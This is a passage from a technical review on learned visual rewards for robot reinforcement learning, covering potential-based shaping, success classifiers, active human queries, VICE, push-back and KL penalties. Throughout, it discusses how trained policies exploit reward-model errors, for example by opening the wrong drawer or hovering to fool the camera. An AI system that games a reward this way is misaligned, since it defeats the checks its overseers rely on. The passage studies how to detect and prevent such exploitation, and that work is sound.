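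VLM-PBRS uses a sigmoid function to limit the network's output to the range from 0 to 1, then multiplies it by 0.9 so that the potential Φ never exceeds 0.9. The potential drops to zero at the last step of a successful episode, so the reward for that step is 1 − Φ(s), which the scaling keeps at 0.1 or more. If Φ could reach 1.5, completing the task would give an immediate reward of −0.5. Finishing would still be the best policy, but a learner might avoid it for a long time. In the experiments, episodes continued after success with a reward of 1 at every further step, so the scaling probably mattered little.

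The comparison method, RL-VLM-F, learns a score from the same kind of answers but uses the score itself as the reward at every step. Müller and Kudenko added the simulator's success reward to both methods. On opening a window and a microwave door, the two did about equally well. On pressing a button, turning on a stove burner and flipping a light switch, RL-VLM-F's score interfered with learning, while VLM-PBRS did better than the success reward alone.

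The accuracy of the vision-language model's (VLM's) answers doesn't explain where using them directly as reward did harm. In a test on images from successful runs, the VLM was right 70% of the time on the burner task, where the direct reward interfered, and 55% of the time on the window task, where it helped. On two other tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the VLM's answers were no better than always picking the same image. On these tasks, the direct reward gave worse results than the success reward alone, while VLM-PBRS gave slightly better ones.

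For the door task, Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a labeller whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 policies at each accuracy level. The policies learned to open the door even when every answer was wrong, so that the potential was higher for images in which the door was further from open. Policies trained with mostly wrong answers tended to learn more slowly at first than policies without shaping, but later overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest this may be due to broader exploration. The success reward in all of these experiments came from the simulator and was exact, so the results show resistance to errors in the visual score but don't establish whether policies would also tolerate errors in the success signal.

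Krack and colleagues trained their potential, Rewarding DINO, to rank camera images in the same order as the simulator's hand-written rewards for 24 tasks. They then trained policies from scratch on eight of those tasks, adding shaping from the potential to a yes-or-no success reward. The success reward alone was enough for some tasks, such as closing a window. Most of the others required either the learned shaping or the hand-written reward, and no policy solved the assembly task with any of the rewards. The paper shows the gains as learning curves but doesn't give numbers for each task. It also doesn't include policies trained directly on the visual score, so the results don't show how much the shaping form contributed.

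*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest measured gains of the three. It trains a progress model on time labels from successful demonstrations and on comparisons within real robot attempts. If a cup slips from the gripper, for example, the scene after the drop has to score lower than the scene before it. The frozen model then supplies the potential. The table gives average success rates after equal training on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on physical arms.

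| Tasks | Success reward only | With Robometer | With Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 36.8% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | 47.4% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 66.4% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 40.9% | 54.6% |
| Three physical insertion tasks | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Three physical object-moving tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

On the 40 simulated tasks, Event2Reward raised success by an average of 18 percentage points over the success reward alone. The physical robot results come from 30 minutes of training, with three runs per task and 20 test episodes per run. In a further plug-insertion test, with one run per method, the robot reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes with shaping and about 45 minutes without it. Robometer's scores also helped overall, but on LIBERO-Goal the policies trained with them ended ten points below those trained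 on the success reward alone.

How much shaping helps depends heavily on the progress model's score. On four LIBERO-10 tasks, Nie and colleagues kept the shaping formula and changed only how they trained the progress model. Success averaged over training was 19.6% with time labels alone and 36.7% when they added comparisons. A model they trained further on comparisons alone ordered the scenes best, but its scores varied by only about 0.002 within a rollout, which left almost no shaping reward.

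All three papers measure success but don't count particular kinds of failure, such as opening the wrong drawer along the way. They show that anchored visual scores can speed up learning, but not whether those scores make such failures more or less common.

### When training stops early

The proof covers only the best possible policy, and a robot usually stops training long before it finds one. What it has learned by then depends on the rewards for individual steps, which shaping changes.

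In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid-world lava task, the potential was minus the distance to the goal. Since the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, stepping into lava earned a shaping reward equal to the remaining distance. This never makes lava the best choice over a whole episode, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, and only the goal also earns the success reward. Yet during the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with shaping based on straight-line distance, compared with 23% without shaping. A physical robot that tries harmful endings early in training may break something.

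In the wall task with a smaller field of view, all ten runs without shaping learned, but three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did and went in loops until time ran out. A negative potential gives a small reward for standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this reward was the cause and raised the potential so that standing still was penalized. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

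A positive potential, like a progress score from 0 to 1, has the opposite problem. Müller and Kudenko showed in 2025 that a step earns negative shaping if it raises the score by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. Suppose a robot performs a 200-step task perfectly and its score rises by 0.005 at each step. At a discount of 0.99, every step from about the halfway point on earns a negative reward. Standing still would earn even less, so the shaping still favors the correct action, but a learner whose value estimates for untried actions start at zero may abandon that action to try others. With a discount of 0.995, which Liang and colleagues used on their physical robot, the problem almost disappears for a task of this length.

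### Where the success signal comes from

Shaping preserves the best policy for whatever success signal the robot receives, so more training can overcome a poor potential but not a faulty success signal. If Robometer's success test were the anchor and fired at the rates Luo and colleagues measured, always opening the wrong drawer would earn the success reward 89% of the time and always opening the right one 73% of the time, so the wrong drawer would remain the better choice even with perfect shaping. Shaping could make matters worse if the same network produces the progress and success scores, because an error common to both would guide the robot towards scenes that the success test wrongly accepts.

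Learned detectors can work if they learn the distinction that matters for the task. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier for the second drawer layout on simulator labels, which count every wrong-object rollout as a failure. They used the classifier's output as a reward, both alone and multiplied by Robometer's score. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Clean success | Success that also opened the upper drawer | Wrong-object failure |
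|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +5.5 | +2.9 | +3.8 |
| Classifier | +12.9 | +2.9 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × classifier | +12.7 | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +11.5 | +1.8 | −1.6 |

The classifier did as well as the simulator's own signal, within the margin of error. Policies trained on it moved slightly further from the initial policy than those trained on Robometer, so weaker optimization doesn't explain their lower rate of wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no measurable improvement. Singh and colleagues' frozen classifiers failed on every physical task, so a task-specific classifier isn't necessarily a safe anchor. Luo and colleagues' classifier also required many labelled rollouts from a simulator, which a physical kitchen doesn't provide.

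An instrumented check measures the outcome directly, for example with a switch that closes when the middle drawer is 54 mm open. Camera angles and similar-looking objects can't cause a false reading. However, someone has to build a check for each task, and it doesn't detect side effects it wasn't built to measure. On the first drawer layout, training on the simulator's completion signal raised clean successes by 10.8 points, but successes in which the robot also pulled out the upper drawer rose by 3.7 points. Preventing that would take a second sensor and a penalty.

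People can judge outcomes that are hard to measure with sensors, and they notice when a robot has opened the wrong drawer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on human-supplied rewards succeeded somewhat more often than those trained on RoboReward, though the samples were small. People can also be fooled, as they were by the claw that hovered in front of an object, but someone standing next to the robot isn't limited to the camera's view.

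The usual objection to human labels is that they take work, but short training runs may not need much. Liang and colleagues trained their robot on the bowl task for 10,000 steps, with at most 240 steps per episode, so it needed at least 42 episodes. A person already had to reset the scene after each one. Pressing a key then to record success or failure would have added little work and kept RoboReward's 45 false successes from counting as real ones. Those false successes could still have ended episodes early unless the person also decided when each attempt was over.

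## Updating the reward model on the robot's own rollouts

A person's success labels can also help correct the reward model itself. In Gumbsch and colleagues' nut experiment, the frozen reward model kept rewarding the same unfinished scenes, although the robot's rollouts contained many images of them that could have served as training examples.

This suggests a loop in which the robot runs its current policy, the new rollouts are labeled, the reward model is trained on them together with its original data, and policy training continues with the corrected scores. If the policy then reaches another scene that the reward model scores too highly, the next batch of rollouts will include it. Labeling is difficult because a robot that trains for three hours can record tens of thousands of frames.

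### Asking a person about the highest-scoring scenes

Singh and colleagues asked a user to label only a few dozen images per training run. In their method, RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), the reward comes from a success classifier as before. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the image that the classifier has scored highest since the last query. The user labels it as a success or failure, and the classifier trains on that label.

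A common rule is to label the examples on which the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. Labeling an uncertain image may improve the classifier's overall accuracy, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the images with the highest scores, and only a high-scoring image can be a false positive. Asking a person to label the top-scoring image therefore checks the scenes most likely to become exploits.

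The same rule would probably have caught the wrong-drawer problem on Luo and colleagues' second layout, where most of the highest-scoring rollouts were wrong-object failures. It would help less with camera illusions, because a user who judges only the image can make the same mistake as the classifier.

### Counting every rollout as a failure

Another option, which takes less work, is to assume the labels. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which trains a classifier to tell success from failure. The user supplies examples of the finished task, which count as successes, and everything the current policy does counts as a failure. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. If the policy finds a scene that the classifier scores too high, that scene soon fills the failure set and its score drops.

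In a simplified version that looks only at images, the ideal classifier's output for a scene s is

C(s) = g(s) / (g(s) + q(s))

where g(s) is how common the scene is among the success examples and q(s) is how common it is in the rollouts, assuming equal numbers of each in training. A scene that appears only in rollouts gets a score of zero, whatever it looks like.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, using failure examples from a random policy. The table shows the final distance from the goal in each simulated task, averaged over five runs.

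| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawling to a point | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal and made almost no progress. In a variant that rewarded reaching the goal at least once, it ended 3.93 metres away, further than it began. The maze results vary too much between runs to show which classifier did better. On the other two tasks, VICE did better than the true success signal, probably because a classifier's score rises gradually near the goal, while the true signal stays at zero until the robot arrives.

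VICE needs no queries but many success examples. Fu and colleagues used 500 for the four-legged robot, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for the pushing task. The classifier can memorize the examples if it has only a few.

VICE-RAQ, also from Singh and colleagues, combines VICE with active queries so that it needs fewer queries. All rollout frames count as failures, and the user still answers queries about the highest-scoring ones. If the user says "yes", the frame becomes a new success example. A "no" changes nothing because the frame already counts as a failure. Singh and colleagues also changed VICE to draw its failures from all stored frames instead of only the latest rollouts, which reduced the robot time it needs.

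The table shows the results on the physical arm. Each method started with 80 success images per task, and only RAQ and VICE-RAQ used the queries.

| Task | Queries | Robot time | Classifier trained once | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

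The person answered one question every two to five minutes, about less than half a percent of the robot's steps. Each success rate comes from ten trials, so the figures are rough, and the difference between RAQ and VICE on the mug and book tasks may partly reflect luck in training. The advantage of combining them is better supported, because it also appeared in simulation with five training runs per method. On the cabinet door task, VICE-RAQ succeeded almost every time in every run, while RAQ and VICE each failed in some runs and the fixed classifier failed in nearly all of its runs.

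*Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) used VICE on a physical arm that practised by alternately doing and undoing a task, such as hanging a cloth on a hook. The success examples came from the last frames of human demonstrations, so nobody had to photograph the goal separately. Success rose by 30 to 70% compared with a policy that only copied the demonstrations. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reward, since the practising robot also had far more experience.

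### When the rollouts start to succeed

Labeling every rollout a failure is nearly accurate at first, when the robot almost always fails, but becomes less accurate as the policy improves. With an ideal classifier, the wrong labels lower the score for success but still leave it above the score for failure. Suppose all the success examples show the finished task. If 10% of rollout frames also show it, the formula above gives the finished task a score of 1/1.1, or 0.91. If every rollout frame shows it, the score is 0.5. An unfinished scene that appears only in rollouts scores zero in either case.

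A real classifier trained with 80 success images can learn to recognize those particular images, perhaps from the lighting or the exact position of a cup. It can then label the robot's own successes as failures while still scoring perfectly on its training data. Sharma and colleagues point out that the classifier's task is easier than the policy's, especially early in training, so its reward can become too sparse for the policy to learn from. To counter this, they limit how sharply the classifier's output can change, blend pairs of training images, and randomly crop and shift the images.

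The same problem affects progress models. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on videos of successful demonstrations to estimate how far the current image lies between a starting image and a goal image. During reinforcement learning, it corrects the network with a step called push-back. If the network estimates progress μ for a rollout frame, its new target is 0.9μ. The network also keeps training on the demonstrations with their original labels, so that push-back doesn't lower every score.

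A scene that appears only in rollouts has nothing to hold its score up. If each update fully reaches its target, a score of 0.8 falls to about 0.28 after ten updates and 0.10 after twenty. A scene that also appears in the demonstrations settles where the two pulls balance. Let p be its demonstration label and k the number of times it appears in the rollout data for each time it appears in the demonstration data. If the two kinds of update pull equally hard, the balance is at p − μ = 0.1kμ, which gives

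μ = p / (1 + 0.1k)

At k = 1, the score of a finished task with label 1 settles at 0.91. But a robot that finishes quickly and then stays at the goal fills its rollouts with images of the finished task, which raises k for those images. At k = 10, their score falls to 0.5. An unfinished scene with label 0.7 and k = 1 settles at 0.64, so the robot would earn more by stopping early. This calculation ignores how changing one scene's score affects similar scenes, but it shows how push-back can penalize a policy that has become good.

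Ayalew and colleagues tested push-back on six tasks from the simulated Meta-World benchmark, with five training runs each and no reward from the simulator. It improved results on several tasks, most clearly on opening a door and hammering. But on the simplest task, moving the arm to a target position, the policy reached its peak success after about 10% of training, and then its returns, measured with the simulator's own reward, fell. The researchers suspect that push-back kept penalizing the policy even when it behaved much like the demonstrations. Returns also fell somewhat without push-back, so push-back may not explain the whole decline.

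The physical-arm experiments used the progress model only to weight recorded demonstrations, without push-back, so there is no evidence yet of how push-back performs in real-robot training.

Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, use a different target. For every rollout frame, they pull the network's estimate toward a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a large variance, which amounts to saying that progress is probably low but uncertain. The full training loss is

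L = L_expert + β · L_push

where L_expert is the error on demonstration videos, L_push is the KL divergence between the estimates for rollout frames and the low-confidence distribution, and β sets the strength of the pull. A successful rollout gets the same target as a failed one, so only the demonstrations keep the score of success from falling. The large variance doesn't protect it either, because the robot's reward depends only on the mean.

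ProgAgent turns the mean into a reward with the potential-based formula. Tan and colleagues say this leaves the best policy unchanged, but their training loop has no separate success reward to define that policy. The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed, so a rollout's return depends almost entirely on the score of its last scene, and an error in that score directly affects the policy.

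The policy learned three simulated tasks in sequence: pressing a button, opening a door and closing a window. Its final success rates were 98.8%, 73.5% and 72.6%, so the pull toward zero evidently didn't stop it from learning to press the button well. Removing the pull lowered the success rate on the window task and the average across all three. Tan and colleagues report that β needs careful tuning for each group of tasks.

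### Treating rollouts as an unlabelled mixture

Xu and Denil avoid mislabelling successful rollouts as failures by leaving all the rollouts unlabelled. They treat the rollouts as a mixture of successes and failures, without knowing which are which, and use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from examples of one class plus unlabelled data.

Let P be the expert demonstrations, U the rollouts, N the failures among the rollouts, and η the share of U that shows success. Write L₁ for the average loss when the correct answer is "success" and L₀ for the average loss when it is "failure". Since the rollouts are a mixture,

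L₀(U) = η L₀(P) + (1 − η) L₀(N)

as long as the robot's successes look like the expert's. Rearranging this gives

(1 − η) L₀(N) = L₀(U) − η L₀(P)

The right-hand side contains only things the engineer has. It therefore gives the average loss on the failures without anyone having to find them. The training loss is

η L₁(P) + max(0, L₀(U) − η L₀(P))

The maximum is needed because a real loss on failures can't be negative, but a large network that memorizes the demonstrations can push the estimate below zero. Xu and Denil's version allows slightly negative values to make training smoother.

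Suppose half the rollout frames show success and η is set to 0.5. The penalty for classifying those frames as successes cancels exactly, and an ideal classifier gives them a score of 1. If the policy improves until 80% of frames show success but η stays at 0.5, part of the penalty remains and the score falls to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Early in training, when perhaps 5% of frames show success, η = 0.5 overstates the proportion of successes, so the classifier may score some failures as successes.

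Xu and Denil acknowledge that η should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed and choose it by trial and error. On their lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The classifier rated nearly everything a failure when η was too low and a success when it was too high.

They applied the loss in two ways. In the first, they trained a classifier to separate success from failure and used its output as the reward. In the second, they kept a frozen reward model and trained a classifier to recognize scenes like those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are reliable. The robot received the predicted reward if the classifier's output was above 0.5 and no reward otherwise. When the gripper left the camera's view, the second version cut the reward immediately.

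Xu and Denil trained the second version both with the positive-unlabelled loss and with every rollout frame counted as a negative example, so it gives the cleanest test of how to treat rollouts. On lifting, policies trained with every rollout frame as a negative improved at first and then slowly got worse, while those trained with the positive-unlabelled loss did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. On stacking cubes, the two performed similarly early on, but the all-negative policies then levelled off and declined, while the positive-unlabelled policies kept improving until they reached the best performance.

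The reward errors on lifting fit this explanation. Counting rollouts as negatives made the predicted reward too low, while using the frozen model without any filter made it too high. A related test with the success classifier showed the memorization directly. When training counted rollouts as failures, the classifier's scores for held-out demonstrations fell during training, although its scores for the training demonstrations stayed high. With the positive-unlabelled loss, both sets of scores stayed high.

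All of these results come from simulation, with five runs per method. The mixture equation also assumes that successful rollouts resemble demonstrations, which may not hold if the robot finds a different way to do the task.

### Retraining general-purpose reward models

The classifiers above learn one task at a time, so a few dozen answers can change them considerably. A general-purpose model such as Robometer has billions of parameters and already scores many tasks. To test whether robot failures can improve Robometer, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 successful and failed robot attempts at 16 tasks.

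They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model ranked attempts at the same task. τ is 1 when the order matches the true one, 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when the order is reversed. Fine-tuning raised τ from 0.436 to 0.802, and the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts grew from 0.141 to 0.302. Training only a small set of added weights, which fits on a single graphics processor, worked almost as well. Qwen3-VL, the vision-language model that Robometer started from, reached only 0.102 after the same fine-tuning, so most of the benefit depended on Robometer's earlier reward training.

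This comparison measures only the reward models' scores, without training policies on them. In a smaller experiment, Liang and colleagues built reward models from simulated data with and without failures, then used them to train policies. Adding 1,929 failed attempts to 1,709 successful ones raised the ranking measure on unseen tasks from 0.74 to 0.92, and policies trained from scratch on two of those tasks learned faster. But both experiments used failures collected beforehand, which didn't include whatever scenes a new policy might discover while training against the updated model.

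*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the full loop on a physical arm. The robot had to stack blocks, open a book, wipe marks off a whiteboard, scoop snacks into a bowl and draw a circle. In each of two rounds, it attempted each kind of task 50 times, and a person recorded success or failure when resetting the scene. After the first round, the team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on those labels because they had found the model too inaccurate without fine-tuning.

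The team trained a world model, a network that predicts how a video will continue given a robot's actions, and used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. During policy training, the reward model picked out the imagined attempts that looked successful, but didn't score the physical ones. The policy then learned to copy the selected attempts, together with the real successes.

| Policy | Average success rate |
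|---|---|
| Initial policy | 46.0% |
| Two rounds of copying real successes | 75.2% |
| Two rounds of copying real and imagined successes | 86.8% |

Most of the gain came from labels that a person provided anyway. The imagined attempts added another 11.6 points, though the reward model could have spoiled that gain by accepting failures. When Guo and colleagues tested its yes-or-no answers on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand, it accepted 8 of 18 failures and 15 of 22 successes. At those rates, if a policy succeeded on 46% of its attempts, about 43% of the accepted ones would be failures. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives.

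Training on the robot's own failures also made the world model more accurate. When the team trained it on demonstrations alone, it generated video of a success for 11 of 20 test clips in which the real robot had failed. Adding the policy's rollouts to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20. Even an accurate reward model couldn't have caught these errors, because the generated video did show a success.

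Guo and colleagues didn't update the reward model after the second round, although they had new labels. Copying accepted attempts also optimizes the reward much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because an attempt that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one with the highest score. The results therefore show that a few hundred labels can make a reward model useful on a physical robot, but not whether it would remain reliable under stronger optimization.

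Generating synthetic failures would take less robot time than collecting real ones. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes generating them by editing the actions in successful rollouts and predicting the outcome with a world model. The resulting videos differed statistically from real failures, so the team did not train the reward model on them for the physical-robot tasks.

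### A moving target

Updating the reward model changes the goal while the policy is still learning to reach it. Rewards stored with earlier rollouts go out of date, so RAQ and VICE-RAQ recompute them with the latest classifier each time the policy trains on them. The policy's estimates of future reward still take time to adjust. Engineers also can no longer judge training by the average reward. Under VICE, the score of a finished task falls from 0.91 to 0.5 as the share of the robot's frames that show success rises from 10% to 100%, so a falling reward curve may mean that the policy is improving.

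The reward model can also forget earlier corrections. VICE-RAQ draws its failure examples from all of the robot's stored experience, so an exploit the policy has abandoned still counts as a failure. PROGRESSOR uses recent rollouts, so images of an exploit disappear from the training data once the policy abandons it. Later updates could then let the exploit's score rise again, and the policy might return to it. ProgAgent's safeguards against forgetting protect the policy's skills on earlier tasks. Only the demonstration videos help its reward model retain what it learned, and they don't contain the exploits.

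### Whether the policy finds the next error

After one false positive is corrected, the policy may start exploiting another. How long this can continue depends on how many kinds of failure score higher than success. In the earlier example of random scoring errors on unfamiliar kinds of failure, a failure outscores success only if its error is at least three standard deviations above average, which happens about 1.35 times in a thousand. One or two corrections should therefore be enough if the robot can produce a thousand kinds of failure, but if it can produce a hundred thousand, about 135 will outscore success, more than the 75 queries that Singh and colleagues used on their longest list.

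In practice, correcting a classifier's score for one image also changes its scores for others. Training it to label an image of a mug beside the coaster as a failure will probably lower the scores of similar images too, which shortens the search for false positives. The same update could raise the score of an unrelated scene and lengthen the search.

The experiments suggest that a policy's search for exploits can end. VICE-RAQ succeeded in all ten trials on each of three physical tasks after at most four hours of training. But RAQ failed every trial with the book even after 75 answers, and VICE failed every trial with the mug despite treating all rollouts as failures. Singh and colleagues report only success rates for these runs, so it is unclear whether the policies kept finding new exploits or the rewards gave them too little to learn from.

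Success rates also can't show whether updating prevents wrong-object failures, which rose together with success in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Training on their task-specific classifier didn't increase these failures, which is some reason for optimism. VICE could in principle learn which drawer to open from pictures of the right one open, because pictures with only the wrong drawer open would appear only among the failures. This is harder with push-back. If the progress model barely distinguishes the two drawers, lowering the score of one also lowers the score of the other, and the demonstrations raise both again.

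## Keeping the policy near demonstrations or its starting behaviour

Engineers can keep the policy away from scenes where the reward model is likely to be wrong, instead of updating the model after the policy has found its errors. One method keeps the robot near states that appear in demonstration videos but does not restrict the actions it takes to reach them. A second method, easily confused with the first, keeps the robot's actions close to those of the initial policy, regardless of which states they lead to.

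The difference matters because demonstrations usually show only successes, while an initial policy also fails. Luo and colleagues' initial drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of rollouts, so this mistake is already part of its starting behaviour, but it would not appear in videos of someone correctly opening the middle drawer.

### A penalty for leaving the demonstrated states

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, built closeness to demonstrations into a visual reward. They first train a network to give each frame s a number u(s), using pairs of frames from the same demonstration. The model's probability that frame i comes after frame j is

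exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j)))

and training raises this probability whenever frame i really was the later one. With u set to zero for the opening frame, the probability that a scene is further along than the start is p(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−u(s))).

The ranking network sees only demonstrations, so its scores elsewhere are extrapolations. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the objective:

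E[log p(s)] − α KL(d_π ‖ d_E)

Here d_π(s) is how often the policy visits scene s, d_E(s) is how often the demonstrations do, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first average is over the scenes the policy visits. The KL divergence is also an average over those scenes, of log(d_π/d_E), so the two terms combine into

E[log p(s) + α log(d_E(s)/d_π(s))]

Nobody can calculate either frequency for camera images, but the objective needs only their ratio, which a classifier can supply. Suppose a classifier D learns to tell demonstration frames from rollout frames, with equal numbers of each. Its ideal output has the same form as VICE's:

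D(s) = d_E(s) / (d_E(s) + d_π(s))

Dividing this by 1 − D(s) cancels the denominators and leaves D/(1 − D) = d_E/d_π. The reward is then

r(s) = log p(s) + α log(D(s)/(1 − D(s)))

The ranking network stays frozen during reinforcement learning. The classifier keeps training on new rollouts, as in VICE, but its positive examples are frames from the whole demonstration, not just the finished task.

Suppose the ranking network wrongly gives an unfamiliar scene p = 0.9, and this scene is 100 times as common in the rollouts as in the demonstrations. A half-finished scene has p = 0.6 and is equally common in both, so its reward is log 0.6, or about −0.51. With α = 1, the unfamiliar scene's reward is about −4.7, so the policy would avoid it. With α = 0.05, its reward is about −0.34, so the policy would prefer it to the half-finished scene.

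The penalty also applies when the robot stays too long in a familiar scene. In Gumbsch and colleagues' nut experiment, the robot could earn reward by holding the nut in a position that every demonstration passes through. If that position filled 5% of the demonstration frames and 80% of the rollout frames, the second term would be α log(0.05/0.8), or −2.8α. This penalty would grow as the robot spent more of its time holding still, making that behaviour less rewarding.

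### Rank2Reward's results

Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward with other methods on eight simulated Meta-World tasks. They trained policies from camera images, with three runs per method, and measured return under the benchmark's own reward. Rank2Reward clearly did best on hammering, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembly. A method that matches whole rollouts to demonstrations did better on opening a door and on pushing.

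The method also beat the ranking score alone, without the classifier, on the first four tasks. This suggests that the classifier helps, but the paper supports the comparison only with learning curves. It also doesn't report the ranking score collected by the policies trained on the ranking score alone, so they may have done worse because they exploited the score or because the score was a poor guide.

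An experiment in a two-dimensional maze gives more direct evidence of the error, although the ranking network's input was the agent's position, not an image. After training on 20 demonstrations, the network gave high scores to regions the demonstrator had never entered, and moving toward higher scores didn't necessarily lead to the goal. During reinforcement learning, the classifier learned to lower the reward in those regions.

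On a physical arm, Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward with GAIL, an older method that rewards the robot only for resembling the demonstrations.

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing past an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
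| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

Rank2Reward learned even the harder tasks in under two hours of robot time. But GAIL is roughly Rank2Reward without the ranking, so these results show that staying near demonstrations isn't enough by itself. The paper includes no run with the same arm trained on the ranking score alone, so we can't tell how much the classifier prevents exploitation on hardware.

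### Keeping actions close to the initial policy

The other kind of constraint needs no demonstrations during training. At each step, an action-level KL penalty subtracts

λ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s))

from the reward, where π₀ is the initial policy and λ sets the strength. The penalty discourages motions that the initial policy almost never makes, such as pressing a wrist camera against the table, but a large enough reward can outweigh it.

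Clipped updates, as in PPO, discourage large changes from the policy that collected the latest batch, rather than from the initial policy. This makes it less likely that one noisy batch ruins the policy, but the policy can still move far from its starting point over many rounds. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, raising an action's probability by more than 20% in one round earned no further credit. An action that became 20% more likely in each of the 38 rounds that updated the policy would end up about 1,000 times as likely.

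Steering a frozen policy with DSRL sets a firmer limit, since the robot can take only actions that the frozen network already produces.

All three methods allow the policy to repeat failures it already makes. On the drawer task, the initial policy succeeds in 17.2% of rollouts, so a policy that always succeeds must have a KL divergence from it of at least log(1/0.172), or 1.76 nats per rollout. The initial policy opens the wrong drawer in 14.1% of rollouts, so the minimum for a policy that always does this is log(1/0.141), or 1.96 nats. A KL limit loose enough to permit reliable success is therefore almost loose enough to let the policy open the wrong drawer every time, and which behaviour it learns depends on the reward.

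### What happens when the policy moves less

Luo and colleagues measured both outcomes at four points during training on the second drawer layout. The table gives averages over five Robometer runs, with changes in percentage points.

| Training rounds | KL per decision (nats) | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
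| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-object failures grew at every checkpoint, with no early period in which only success improved. Stopping after 20 rounds would have roughly halved the added failures but given up more than half of the added success. Luo and colleagues conclude that gentler optimization only slows the growth of these failures. Changing the reward mattered more than limiting how far the policy moved, since policies trained on Robometer's score multiplied by the success classifier's output moved slightly further without increasing wrong-object failures.

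These are four stages of the same runs, not separate runs with different penalties. In two drawer runs that trained only a selector among 24 noise sequences, the team used GRPO, an algorithm that compares rewards within small groups of rollouts, and added an explicit penalty on KL divergence from the initial selector, with a coefficient of 0.04. Wrong-object failures still rose to more than 80% of test rollouts in both. The selector's divergence cannot exceed log 24, so the penalty could never be larger than about 0.13. This is weak compared with the rewards, which GRPO rescales to a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the team didn't test a stronger penalty.

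Few robot studies vary the KL weight while training against a learned visual reward. The closest is *FDPP* (2025), which fine-tunes diffusion policies on a reward learned from human preferences. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block until it covers at least 90% of a target. The policy hardly changed with a large KL weight, while a small one let it follow the preferences more closely but could make it much worse at the task. The effect of the weight was less clear on two stacking tasks.

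The preference reward in *FDPP* didn't include the original goal, so the policy that lost the ability to do the task was forgetting something this reward had never encouraged. This forgetting is a good reason to use a KL penalty, but it differs from exploiting a reward that is meant to measure success. No one has measured how strong a penalty would have to be to stop a robot from opening the wrong drawer, or how often the robot would still succeed at that strength.

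### The case for comparing visited states

Small changes in action can also add up. Suppose a robot's hand moves 1 mm up or down at each of 300 steps, and the initial policy chooses each direction half the time. If training raises the chance of moving up to 60%, the action distributions differ by only 0.02 nats at each step. But the hand ends 60 mm higher on average, and under the initial policy it would end that high only a few times in 10,000 rollouts. By the last step, the distributions of hand positions differ by 6 nats.

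*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found the same effect in a simulator of people with diabetes. The proxy reward penalized the cost of insulin, and the policy learned to give slightly less of it. Its actions stayed close to the initial policy's, but the simulated patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

They therefore propose a penalty on the change in a policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of states, or of states and actions, that it visits. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ over what the initial policy visits, they prove that

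G_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [G_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

G_true and G_proxy are the gains in average true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the initial policy. The χ² divergence is the average of d_π/d₀ − 1 over what the new policy visits, where d_π and d₀ are the occupancy measures of the new and initial policies. KL averages the logarithm of d_π/d₀, so χ² penalizes visits to states the initial policy rarely visits much more heavily than KL does.

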